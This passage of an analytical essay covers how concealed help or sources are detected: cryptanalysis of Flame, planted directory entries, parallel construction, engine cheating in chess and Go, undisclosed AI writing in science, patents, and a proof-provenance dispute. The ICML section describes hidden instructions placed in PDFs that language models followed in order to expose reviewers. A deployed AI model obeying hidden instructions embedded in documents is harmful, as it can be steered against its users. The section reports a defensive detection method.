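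To make such a pair, a forger exploits how MD5 processes a file block by block, updating a 128-bit internal state after each block. Two files with different beginnings leave MD5 in different states, so the forger tries huge numbers of small additions until the states differ only in a pattern he can cancel. He then adds specially built pairs of blocks, one block to each file, and each pair cancels part of the remaining difference until the states are equal. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, and his colleagues published a method for this in 2007. The next year, they and other researchers used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate and prove the danger.

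In June 2012 Stevens examined the certificate from Flame. He had only the forged half of the pair, but blocks that cancel differences have to satisfy so many conditions that he could work out from one file how the other must have differed. The attack matched no published one, and he said that designing it had "required world-class cryptanalysis." He and Max Fillinger later reconstructed much of the method from that single certificate, including the sequence of four pairs of blocks.

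Flame's makers clearly had excellent mathematicians, which narrowed the suspects to a few governments and perhaps some very unusual private groups. But the identification came from officials, who told The Washington Post that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together. The makers could have hidden their skill better by using Stevens's published method, which would have pointed to nobody in particular, but perhaps they had developed their own first.

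### Planted markers

Someone who suspects a leak can test for it by planting a marker, a detail that could have come from only one source, and seeing whether it turns up elsewhere. A good marker can confirm the leak with one appearance, because an honest rival would almost never produce it by chance. Inferring a leak from a rival's successes takes many cases, since each success could be luck.

Rural Telephone Service, a small phone company in Kansas, put some invented entries in its directory. A publisher called Feist then published a larger directory in which 1,309 listings were identical to Rural's. Four of them were Rural's inventions, which proved that Feist had copied. The other matches alone proved little, because two accurate directories of the same town should agree. Rural still lost in the Supreme Court in 1991, because facts such as names and phone numbers can't be copyrighted.

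In 2011 Google used the same trick on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its engineers made Google return unrelated web pages for about 100 nonsense search terms, such as "hiybbprqag," and within weeks Bing returned the same pages for several of them. Microsoft replied that clicks by consenting users were one of many signals Bing learned from. Conference organisers have since planted hidden text in papers to catch reviewers who hand their work to an AI.

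Markers can also identify who leaked a document. If an official varies the wording in ten places, with two versions of each, he can make 1,024 distinct copies and give one to each recipient. A journalist who quotes a long enough passage reveals whose copy he had.

Parallel construction is a fairly good defence against false markers. If Feist had phoned every number before printing it, it would have left out the four invented people, just as a drug shipment that exists only in a trafficker's lie never reaches a court. But the attempt to check can itself be visible. Suppose smugglers who suspect a wiretap mention an imaginary white van at a truck stop, on one phone only. If police cars are waiting there that night, the smugglers know that phone is tapped. The Germans could have tested Enigma the same way, by radioing the position of a supply ship that did not exist and watching for a British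 aircraft. The British rule that an aircraft must sight a ship before anyone attacked it would not have helped, because the aircraft's arrival would have revealed that the British were reading Enigma.

### Why most sources stay hidden

American defendants rarely get to run such tests, because most plead guilty, and a plea normally ends the search for evidence before a judge has ruled on it.

If a defendant persists, the government can drop the case. Robert Litt told Human Rights Watch that when the intelligence agencies say a secret is too valuable to risk, their view "carries the day." DEA trainers called dismissal "the last resort" for protecting the information behind a whisper stop. A dismissal benefits the defendant, but the public still doesn't learn about the source, and the agency can use it again against someone whose lawyer is less persistent.

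Prosecutors have demanded that defendants prove what the government is hiding. In Syed Ali's case, they objected that he did not offer "a scintilla of evidence" that intelligence intercepts existed. In *United States v. Daoud*, they argued that a defendant must show that the evidence he wants would significantly change the strength of his case, even though Daoud had not seen that evidence. Prosecutors in *United States v. Thomas* wrote that a surveillance technique is discoverable only if the government is using evidence from it. Under a narrow reading of "using," an intercept that only told agents where to look might not count.

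In Ali's case, prosecutors raised the practical concern that every court could end up having to search for surveillance only distantly connected to the charges. His lawyer, Simon Azar-Farr, called this a scare argument and said that judges could decide from the facts of each case whether to order a check. Azar-Farr's argument seems stronger, since not many marijuana cases start, as Ali's did, with a terrorism investigation.

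People who face no charges have an even harder time. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or certainly would. The government had assured the Court that defendants would receive notice and could bring the challenge, but prosecutors were not giving notice at the time. Schott could sue without knowing about the surveillance because he could complain about the traffic stop and had video of it.

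Researchers have to work mainly from cases in which concealment failed or the government chose to end it. In Reason's *Federal Agencies May Be Regularly Hiding Surveillance Methods in Criminal Cases*, Sarah St. Vincent, who wrote the Human Rights Watch study, said of researching a cover-up, "You're not supposed to know what happened." If 50 hidden sources have come to light, there were 100 in total if half are discovered and 50,000 if one in a thousand is, and the 50 known cases would look much the same either way.

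The known cases also make concealment look clumsier than it probably is. They include an officer who talked on a recorded line and a deputy who stopped a man who had a dashcam for a violation he had not committed. An officer who waits for a real violation and says nothing to the dispatcher is much less likely to become a known case. Similarly, if another cipher designed in the 1970s resists an attack that no academic has yet discovered, nobody outside the agency that knows the attack can tell.

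## When computer advice is passed off as human play

Chess and Go players have had access to superhuman programs for years, and some have secretly consulted them during games on a hidden phone or second screen. Outsiders see the person make the move but not the program that suggested it. Few other activities offer such good data on this kind of concealment, because organisers record every move, millions of honest games show how people normally play, and anyone can run the same programs afterwards.

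The programs are far stronger than any human. In Go, AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. In chess, the free program Stockfish 16 has a rating of 3544, while Magnus Carlsen is the only person above 2800, according to the lecture slides *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75 percent in their games. With a 700-point lead, Stockfish should concede fewer than two points in 100 games.

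### Counting the program's moves

Good players find many of the moves a chess program ranks first without help, and in some positions almost anyone would, so an official who counts how often a suspected player chose those moves can be misled. Vladimir Kramnik faced accusations based on such a count in 2006. According to ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*, the count was correct, but many of the matching moves were forced, and without them his rate of agreement with the program was normal.

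Kenneth Regan, a professor and chess master who advises FIDE, the international chess federation, explained his method for detecting computer help to tournament officials in *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025). A program evaluates the possible moves in each position. A statistical model, fitted to a large number of games, then converts the gaps between these evaluations into the probability that an honest player with a given rating would pick the best move. That probability is close to 1 when one move wins and the others lose, and much lower when five moves are about equally good.

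Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of matches. Regan compares it with the actual number, M, by calculating a z-score, which Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write as

z = (M − Σrᵢ) / √[Σrᵢ(1 − rᵢ)]

where rᵢ is the probability of a match in position i. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 250 analysed moves in a nine-round tournament. Players at that level match Stockfish on about half their moves, so she would be expected to match on about 125. If 50 of the positions have an obvious best move and she finds all of them, the other 75 matches must come from the remaining 200 positions, which gives her about a 37.5 percent chance of matching in each. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.375 × 0.625), or 6.85. If she matches 150 times, her z-score is 25/6.85, about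 3.65. An honest player would do that well in about one tournament in 7,600.

Her z-score depends heavily on the assumptions. If 90 positions had an obvious best move instead of 50, the expected total would be 150 and her z-score would be zero. Regan reports that when he examines a suspicious result closely, he most often finds that the player had easier choices than usual. She may also have improved faster than her rating. Expected agreement rises only from 39 percent for players rated 1400 to 61 percent for those rated 2800, so if she now plays like someone rated 2400, her z-score falls to about 1.9.

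### A threshold for thousands of players

The full analysis takes hours per game, so Regan screens players first with a simpler test. It scores each player on a scale modeled on the number of heads in a hundred coin tosses, where 50 is normal for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. According to the slides *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a score of 65 is an amber alert, 70 is orange and 75 is red.

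About one honest player in 750 scores 65 or more on Regan's screening by chance, and about one in 30,000 scores 70 or more. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so officials should expect more than a hundred false amber alerts (65 or more) and about three false orange ones (70 or more) annually. In 2023 the screening gave a 75 to a player rated in the 1400s who had won only four points out of nine.

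Regan relies on the full test for a verdict. He treats a z-score of 2.5 as strong support for other evidence, such as a suspicious device, and would consider judging on statistics alone only at 5. A score of 5 occurs by chance about once in 3.5 million results, or roughly once in 35 years of FIDE events.

A high z-score is weaker evidence of cheating in person than online, because cheating is much more common online. Regan estimates that one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in person, compared with about one in 50 online. If officials test 100,000 players and accuse everyone with a z-score of at least 4, they will accuse about three honest people. In person, there would be only 10 to 20 cheaters to catch, so even if officials caught them all, between an eighth and a quarter of the accused would be innocent. Online, they would catch about 2,000 cheaters and still accuse only about three honest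 players.

Public accusers often skip this arithmetic. From 2023 Kramnik, a former world champion, published winning streaks and accuracy figures for named players and called for investigations. He denied that publishing statistics meant accusing anyone. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) reports that experts consulted by a FIDE panel found the streaks of one of these players, Hikaru Nakamura, consistent with normal play. A player with thousands of online games, many against much weaker opponents, will have some remarkable streaks, and a critic who picks one out afterwards ignores the other games. Another player, David Navara, told FIDE that Kramnik's accusations had led to panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. FIDE's ethics commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission issues a decision* (2026). He could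 still appeal the decision.

### What a few hints are worth

A player who copies every move from a program can be caught in one game. Over 25 moves, five of them obvious, someone rated 2100 should match the program 12.5 times on average, and matching all 25 gives a z-score of 5.8. A careful cheater therefore takes advice only occasionally.

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured how much occasional advice improves results. Two copies of Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, while a full-strength copy could choose a limited number of White's moves. Keren averaged each result over a million games, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without help, White scored 0.51.

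| Hints allowed per game | Average score, random moments | Average score, chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

For the right-hand column, the helper stepped in when its move would improve White's prospects by more than a set amount. Keren then tried a better rule that compared the gain from helping now with the expected gain from waiting. This raised the score to 0.71 with one hint and 0.82 with two. By the usual formula, the single hint was worth about 140 rating points.

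People waste good positions more often than programs do. After comparing the programs with human games at the same level, Keren estimated that one well-timed hint would give a human player a score of about 0.63, which corresponds to about 85 rating points. To provide such a hint, the helper has to watch the game, anticipate the player's mistakes and get a message through at the right moment. A player who looks at a phone whenever he can slip away would get a benefit closer to the estimate for hints at random moments. Keren tested only one level of play, and grandmasters make fewer large mistakes for a helper to correct.

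Regan has roughly estimated that his method has a fair chance of detecting a cheater who takes at least three hints a game over six to nine rounds. The 2100-rated player's numbers are consistent with this. Outside the obvious positions, each hint adds an average of 0.625 matches, because she would have found the move herself 37.5 percent of the time. Three hints a game for nine rounds add about 17 matches, for a z-score of about 2.5. One hint a game over the same nine rounds gives a z-score of only 0.8, and at that rate she would have to play about 330 games before her z-score averaged 5.

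Even that may be optimistic, because if one hint a game is worth 85 to 140 points, a regular cheater's rating will eventually rise to reflect it. Honest players at the higher rating match the program about 0.4 to 0.6 times more per game than players at her old rating, and the hint adds only about 0.6 matches. Most or all of her excess matches would then disappear, and an investigator would have to notice the rise in her rating, but honest players' ratings also rise when they improve.

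A cheater can also keep the number of his moves that match the computer's at a normal level by playing a little worse on easy moves. Turk and Polson designed a test for this that checks whether a player's accuracy rises just after the position becomes difficult. They set it so that an honest player would have at most a 1 percent chance of ever being flagged, and it raised no false alarms in 400 simulated honest matches. In simulated 40-game matches, the test detected almost nobody who took advice on five or fewer of his 40 moves per game, but it detected 15 percent of those who took advice on eight moves, 79 percent of those who took it on twelve, and all of those who took it on twenty.

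The simulated cheaters behaved in the way the test was designed to detect, so real detection rates could be lower. Regan's estimate of three hints a game is more optimistic, but it is for a different test and perhaps a lower standard of proof. By either estimate, a player who gets one or two well-timed hints a game could gain a great deal with little risk of statistical detection.

### The Hans Niemann dispute

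On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Carlsen, then the world champion, at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and implied that Niemann had cheated. The next day Chess.com, a large online chess site, removed Niemann from the site and from its million-dollar championship.

Niemann publicly admitted on 6 September that he had cheated online when he was 12 and 16. He said he had never cheated while streaming or, except at 12, for prize money, according to Michigan Public's *Hans Niemann is accused of cheating in more than 100 chess games* (2022). He strongly denied ever cheating in person.

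In October Chess.com published a 72-page report concluding that Niemann had "likely cheated in more than 100 online chess games" between July 2015 and August 2020. Some of the games were for prize money, some were played while he was streaming, and some took place when he was already 17. Doggers noted in *Niemann Has Likely Cheated In More Than 100 Online Chess Games* that Regan agreed with the site about the online games. In his later analysis for FIDE, Regan put the number at 32 to 55.

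Chess.com called Niemann's rise in face-to-face chess "statistically extraordinary." But PC Gamer's *Chess scandal re-ignites* reported that the site lacked concrete statistical evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and Nakamura for defamation that month, seeking $100 million. According to KRDO, his lawsuit rejected as "false" the site's claim that he had privately confessed in 2020. The Irish Times' *Magnus Carlsen and chess prodigy Hans Niemann settle dispute over cheating claims* (2023) reported that a judge dismissed the case in June 2023 and the parties settled in August. Chess.com reinstated Niemann. In *Chess.com Concludes Legal Dispute With Hans Niemann, Niemann To Return To Chess.com*, it stood by its report, including its finding of "no determinative evidence" that he had cheated in person. Carlsen acknowledged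 that finding and said he was willing to play Niemann again.

Regan also examined the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's other in-person tournaments and found no statistical evidence of cheating. Carlsen objected that Regan's method cannot detect help with only one move per game, according to TarjeiJS in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. In December 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason. FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* explains that the commission cleared him of making a reckless accusation because Niemann's confession and the Chess.com report had given Carlsen reasonable grounds for suspicion.

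Carlsen was right about the method's limits, but they apply to every player in the tournament, including him. Regan's result is good evidence that Niemann did not rely heavily on a program in those events. It cannot rule out a rare hint, though nobody has produced evidence of one. The online games made people more suspicious of Niemann but added no evidence about how he played in St Louis.

### A phone under the table

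Physical evidence can settle such a case without a statistical model. On 15 December 2024, during the Chinese team championship in Go, referees making a routine check caught Qin Siyue, a young professional, with a phone. Officials reviewed video footage, took testimony, and concluded that she had entered the venue early that morning to hide the phone and had used an AI program on it during her game, according to Global Times' *Chinese Go player Qin Siyue banned for 8 years for AI cheating* (2025). She tried to conceal this when they questioned her. The Chinese Go association banned her for eight years.

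Chinese media reported that 73 percent of her moves matched the program's, and that her win rate had risen from 39 percent in 2023 to 71 percent in 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans Teenage Go Player for Using AI to Cheat* (2025). The increase had raised suspicions, but young players sometimes improve quickly, and the 73 percent means little without the normal match rate for those positions. A search can also expose a player who has used a program only once, but referees can search a playing hall much more easily than the home of someone playing online.

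In an online match in September 2020, a 13-year-old Korean professional beat a member of the national team. Her opponent complained, she admitted using an AI program, and the Korean association suspended her for a year, Park (2020) reported in The Korea Times.

Her confession let researchers measure how much the cheating had shown in her moves. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used another program to estimate how much each move reduced her chance of winning, compared with the best move available. Over the first 50 moves, she lost an average of 1.02 percentage points per move in the game where she cheated and 2.35 in her 51 other professional games. The difference was statistically significant, but individual moves vary a lot. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that about one honest game in 70 would look as good by chance. Since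 she had played 52 games, this result would not have been enough to convict her without the confession. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) tried to identify cheating from single games and concluded that full automation was not possible.

Confessions are strong evidence, but people seldom confess before they are accused, and they may admit only part of what they did. Other signals, such as move times, are weaker. A player who spends as long on easy moves as on difficult ones may be waiting for a program, but a cheater who knows this can pretend to think longer about the difficult ones. Turk and Polson leave adding clock times to their test for future work.

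Failing to explain a good move is also poor evidence of cheating. Strong players often choose moves by intuition and explain them badly, while a cheater who studies the game with a program afterwards can explain it very well. Chess.com called the explanations and behaviour surrounding Niemann's win over Carlsen "bizarre," but two leading grandmasters who advised FIDE considered his games normal for a grandmaster.

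### Fields without ratings

Good timing probably matters in science and strategy too. A research director or general who consulted an AI advisor only on the most important decisions might get much of the benefit while making nearly all decisions alone. But Keren's helper knew which moments mattered, whereas a director or general may recognise a decisive choice only years later.

Regan's statistics carry over much less well to fields like chemistry. He has a rating for every player, hundreds of comparable decisions from each tournament, and a short list of legal moves that a program can rank. A chemist may make only a few important choices a year, and nobody has measured how often chemists of similar ability choose well. If the chemist's advisor is a private program, an investigator may also have no program to compare those choices with.

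Scientists usually have to give reasons for their conclusions, whereas chess players can move without explaining why. Colleagues can question a scientist's reasons, but the scientist has months to prepare answers and can run an experiment that reaches the same conclusion another way. A chess player with a few minutes on the clock doesn't have time to work out a second way to reach a move.

Physical and documentary evidence carries over best from games to science. Referees caught Qin because she had to bring a phone into the hall. A scientist who consults an AI advisor may similarly leave behind messages, account records or a chat log, and an investigator who obtained them would not need to know how good the scientist's ideas normally are.

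## When AI research and inventions are presented as human work

Scientists, unlike players at some tournaments, aren't searched for phones they could use to get advice from an AI system. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind it, to write and edit many papers, and few have mentioned it. Outsiders can estimate how common this is from the papers' wording, but they can't tell from it who had the ideas.

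### Estimating AI use from surplus words

Language models overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured this overuse by adapting a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. They counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and used each word's trend in 2021 and 2022 to predict how often it would appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, which suggests that at least 5.2 percent of the 2024 abstracts had gone through a language model.

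To get a better minimum estimate of AI use, the researchers counted abstracts containing any word from a group. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate group of ten common words, such as "crucial" and "insights," it was 13.4 points higher. They concluded that scientists had used AI on at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024. During the pandemic, nearly all the excess words were about the subject, such as "respiratory," but in 2024 nearly all were style words, which a new research topic could hardly explain.

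The true share could be much higher, because some authors would have used these words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for this with the formula

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

where β is the share of papers that AI helped to write, q is the share that contain the word, and p is the share that would have contained it without AI. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33 percent. The excess is 17 points, but AI can add the word only to the 67 percent of abstracts that would have lacked it, so the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about 25 percent.

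If the group of words is well chosen, nearly every AI-edited paper contains at least one of them, so the minimum estimate comes close to the true share of AI-edited papers. Holzwarth and her colleagues applied this method to the full texts of 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They estimated that AI had helped with 77 percent of those published in 2025 and 89 percent of those published that December.

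These figures depend heavily on p, a forecast of how people would have written without AI. Suppose 95 percent of papers contain a word from the group and the forecast was 60 percent. The formula then gives 88 percent. But scientists may have picked up the words from reading AI prose. If 80 percent would now use one unaided, the formula gives 75 percent, and if 90 percent would, it gives 50 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem but note that some authors now avoid the telltale words, which lowers the estimate. They also cite a mid-2025 survey in which over 70 percent of researchers said they used AI for help with writing.

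Other methods give far lower figures. A study described in NTU Singapore's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) used the commercial detector Pangram and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4 percent of biomedical papers from 2025. The two results are compatible if most authors use AI for light editing, which changes a few words but leaves no passage a detector would flag as AI-written.

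### The gap between use and disclosure

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70 percent had a policy on AI, which nearly always required authors to disclose its use. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate was rising, but He and Bu estimated that in early 2025 there were still about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI for each one that declared it.

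That ratio may overstate how rarely authors disclose AI use, because the sample leaned towards open-access papers. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew a random sample that included subscription journals and found disclosures in 3.7 percent of engineering papers from 2025. Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration, published 79 of the 98 papers with disclosures. Without Elsevier, the rate was 1.3 percent. So authors disclose much more often when a publisher asks them directly, though still not often. If engineers used AI as much as biomedical authors did in 2025, about one in 20 of those who used it disclosed it.

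Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research journals. It flagged 23 percent of the abstracts from 2024, compared with 0.22 percent of those written before ChatGPT. If the detector still made errors at the earlier rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be false alarms. The association required authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than a quarter did, according to a Nature report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

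Some of this is deliberate. In a 2025 Nature survey, 17 percent of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47 percent said they would be willing to, according to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*. But an author who sees a language model as a better spell-checker may not realise they need to declare it, and the rules are often vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that none of the four major computer science societies it examined expl ​ain what details a disclosure should contain.

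### What the words leave out

None of these methods can show whether an author used a program to polish their English or to supply their argument. Evanko and Di Natale say their detector could not distinguish AI writing from AI translation or editing. Much of this AI use is probably translation and editing, since Holzwarth and her colleagues estimated that 85 percent of papers from South Korea used AI in 2025, compared with 28 percent of those from the United Kingdom.

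The methods also miss people who use AI for the research and write the paper themselves. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) examined AI disclosures in economics working papers. Of the disclosures detailed enough to assess, about four in five mentioned tasks such as coding, data preparation or analysis. A detector flagged the prose of only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any. In unusually frank acknowledgements, Fourie credits one AI model with drafting the text, another with coordinating the revision and a third with helping to prepare the code.

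An economist who gets a research question from an AI system and writes it up in her own words would not be counted in any of these estimates, while one who thought of the question herself and had a program tidy her introduction might be. The 89 percent figure is therefore evidence that nearly everyone has access to the tools, but it is of little help in finding out where ideas come from.

Word counts used to detect AI writing also go out of date. Cokyasar found that engineers' use of "crucial" fell by 21 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second, while their use of "robust" rose by 32 percent. Either the models had changed or authors had learned which words to delete.

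### Hidden phrases at a machine learning conference

The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used planted markers to catch reviewers who relied on AI. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain that reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other allowed it to help them understand papers and polish reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the policy allowing AI had to work under the ban.

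The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. There are more than ten billion possible pairs, so an honest reviewer would almost never use both phrases by accident. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80 percent of the time.

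The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and a person checked each case. The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, from 398 of these reviewers who had been required to review because they had submitted papers themselves. They later estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review.

The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, but a larger share of those by reviewers under the ban, the only people who could break it. The method also missed anyone who removed the hidden text, edited the phrases out or used a model that didn't follow the instruction. News of the trick was public for almost the whole reviewing period, and the organisers thought they had probably caught only the most careless users. A reviewer who asked an AI system what was wrong with a paper, checked its objections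 and wrote them up himself would not have been caught. His checks would have given him a separate basis for the same criticisms, and probably made the review better.

Other conferences have copied the idea. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a researcher found a similar hidden prompt in the version of her paper that NeurIPS, another large conference, sent to reviewers. She called it a "poor mechanism" that would not fix peer review's larger problems. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, defended it as "viable and feasible."

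### Patents and the human inventor

A scientist who admits to using AI risks some embarrassment, but an inventor who does so could lose the patent. Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, filed patent applications that named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that under US law an inventor must be a human being.

USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) repeated that rule and replaced the agency's guidance of February 2024. Examiners are to apply the same standard, conception, to every invention, whether or not AI played a part. Courts define conception as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the inventor's mind. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that the case law had not changed. In their view, a new administration was encouraging examiners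 to read the same cases more favorably to applicants.

Patent examiners seldom have a reason to ask about AI. According to Dinsmore's *Revised Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (Implements Executive Order 14179)*, the Office presumes that the people named on an application are the true inventors. Thaler lost because he told the Office that a machine had made the inventions, and he might well have got his patents if he had named himself as the inventor.

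Suppose a chemist asks an AI advisor for a compound that blocks a certain protein. The AI gives her a structure and a way to make it, and she makes the compound and finds that it works. She has done useful work, but it is doubtful that she conceived the compound, and if no human did, nobody can patent it. If she says she thought of it while reading about similar compounds, she may get 20 years of exclusive rights. Laboratory tests could not expose the lie, because the compound works equally well whoever conceived it.

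A lawsuit might, since a company she sues for copying the compound can argue that the patent is invalid because she was not the inventor. It can then use discovery to demand relevant documents, potentially including her stored conversations with the AI system. She has a serious problem if the structure first appears in the program's reply on 11 March and in her notebook on 12 March. But if it appears in her own question on 11 March, because she had already drawn the compound and was asking how to make it, the log is strong evidence that she was the inventor.

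The law firm Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution. The advice is sensible for honest inventors, but it also shows less honest ones what kind of record to create. A chemist who expects a dispute could sketch several variations on the machine's compound and date them, much as a police officer who has received a tip looks for a traffic violation to justify a stop. Her opponent would need her conversation with the AI to see whether the compound or the sketches came first, but she may have deleted it long before anyone threatened to sue, or run the program on her own computer without keeping a log. Most patents never reach a court, so a false account of an invention will usually go unexamined.

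### Mathematicians who credit the machine

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, authors often openly describe what AI contributed. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) is about minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using the least total length of links. Its authors write that they developed the ideas behind two of its theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra," an OpenAI model. They also used the model to improve the writing, and they verified the content themselves.

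Other papers give a more detailed account of what people and AI each contributed. *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees* (2026) builds on its author's master's thesis, which had already improved on the best known method. He gave the thesis to ChatGPT, which suggested replacing its component-splitting approach with a different formulation. Combining that formulation with the ideas in the thesis simplified the analysis and strengthened the result. The paper also lists the ideas that were his own, including the pairwise matching construction. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists what each of three models did, such as refining an algorithm or checking proofs. *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) identifies the parts of the paper that two AI models "materially affected."

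Mathematicians can be this candid because readers can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it, and because no rule requires a theorem to have a human inventor. Requests for disclosure probably help too. The statements in that paper and in *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* have the same heading and share most of a sentence, so both seem to follow a template.

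But readers have to take the division of credit on trust. If a program had suggested the matching construction and the author claimed it as his own, the paper would be just as correct. The disclosures also don't show how many other mathematicians used AI without saying so.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 two groups disagreed publicly about where a proof had come from. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A $1 million Millennium Prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up," reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official statement allows four kinds of answer, two of which allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

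Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had been working privately on forced flows. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, Buckmaster says that on 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes equations that leaves out viscosity. They used several AI models and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

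On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the full Navier–Stokes equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of the work. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. The agents first solved an Euler problem without an outside force. Staff then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September.

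Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the unpublished work. He called the word "forced" a "bright red flag," because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. He says he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on the Codex sessions and got no answer. He also wrote that he was "not accusing anyone of anything" and did not know whether OpenAI had used the data. He called for an independent investigation.

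OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It says that it gave all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents, that the proofs differ significantly, and that it recognises the pair reached the forced Euler result first. It concedes that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

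The groups also disagree about how much people contributed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Alpöge that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input," but Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI says its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups of agents. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much mathematics. An AI company has a commercial reason to understate the human contribution to a discovery, unlike a patent applicant, who has a reason to overstate it.

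### Why independence is hard to prove

The similarity of the two approaches is weaker evidence than it first appears, because both teams relied heavily on a published strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they might have found that strategy whether or not anyone at OpenAI had heard of Buckmaster. An unusual step or mistake shared only by OpenAI's proof and the pair's private drafts would be much stronger evidence, like the four invented people in the Kansas phone directory.

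Even if nobody saw a draft, the rumour was useful. Like an unsourced tip, it suggested that current AI could solve the problems, but not how. The rumour was also wrong, because the pair had solved an Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI acted on it anyway, in an effort that company representatives said would have cost a customer $15 million. A judge applying the test from the South Boston warehouse case would ask whether the earlier knowledge had prompted the search. By OpenAI's own account, it had. Mathematicians have no exclusionary rule, and following up a rumour is not misconduct, but "independent" then applies only to how the agents found the proof, not to the decision to look for it that week.

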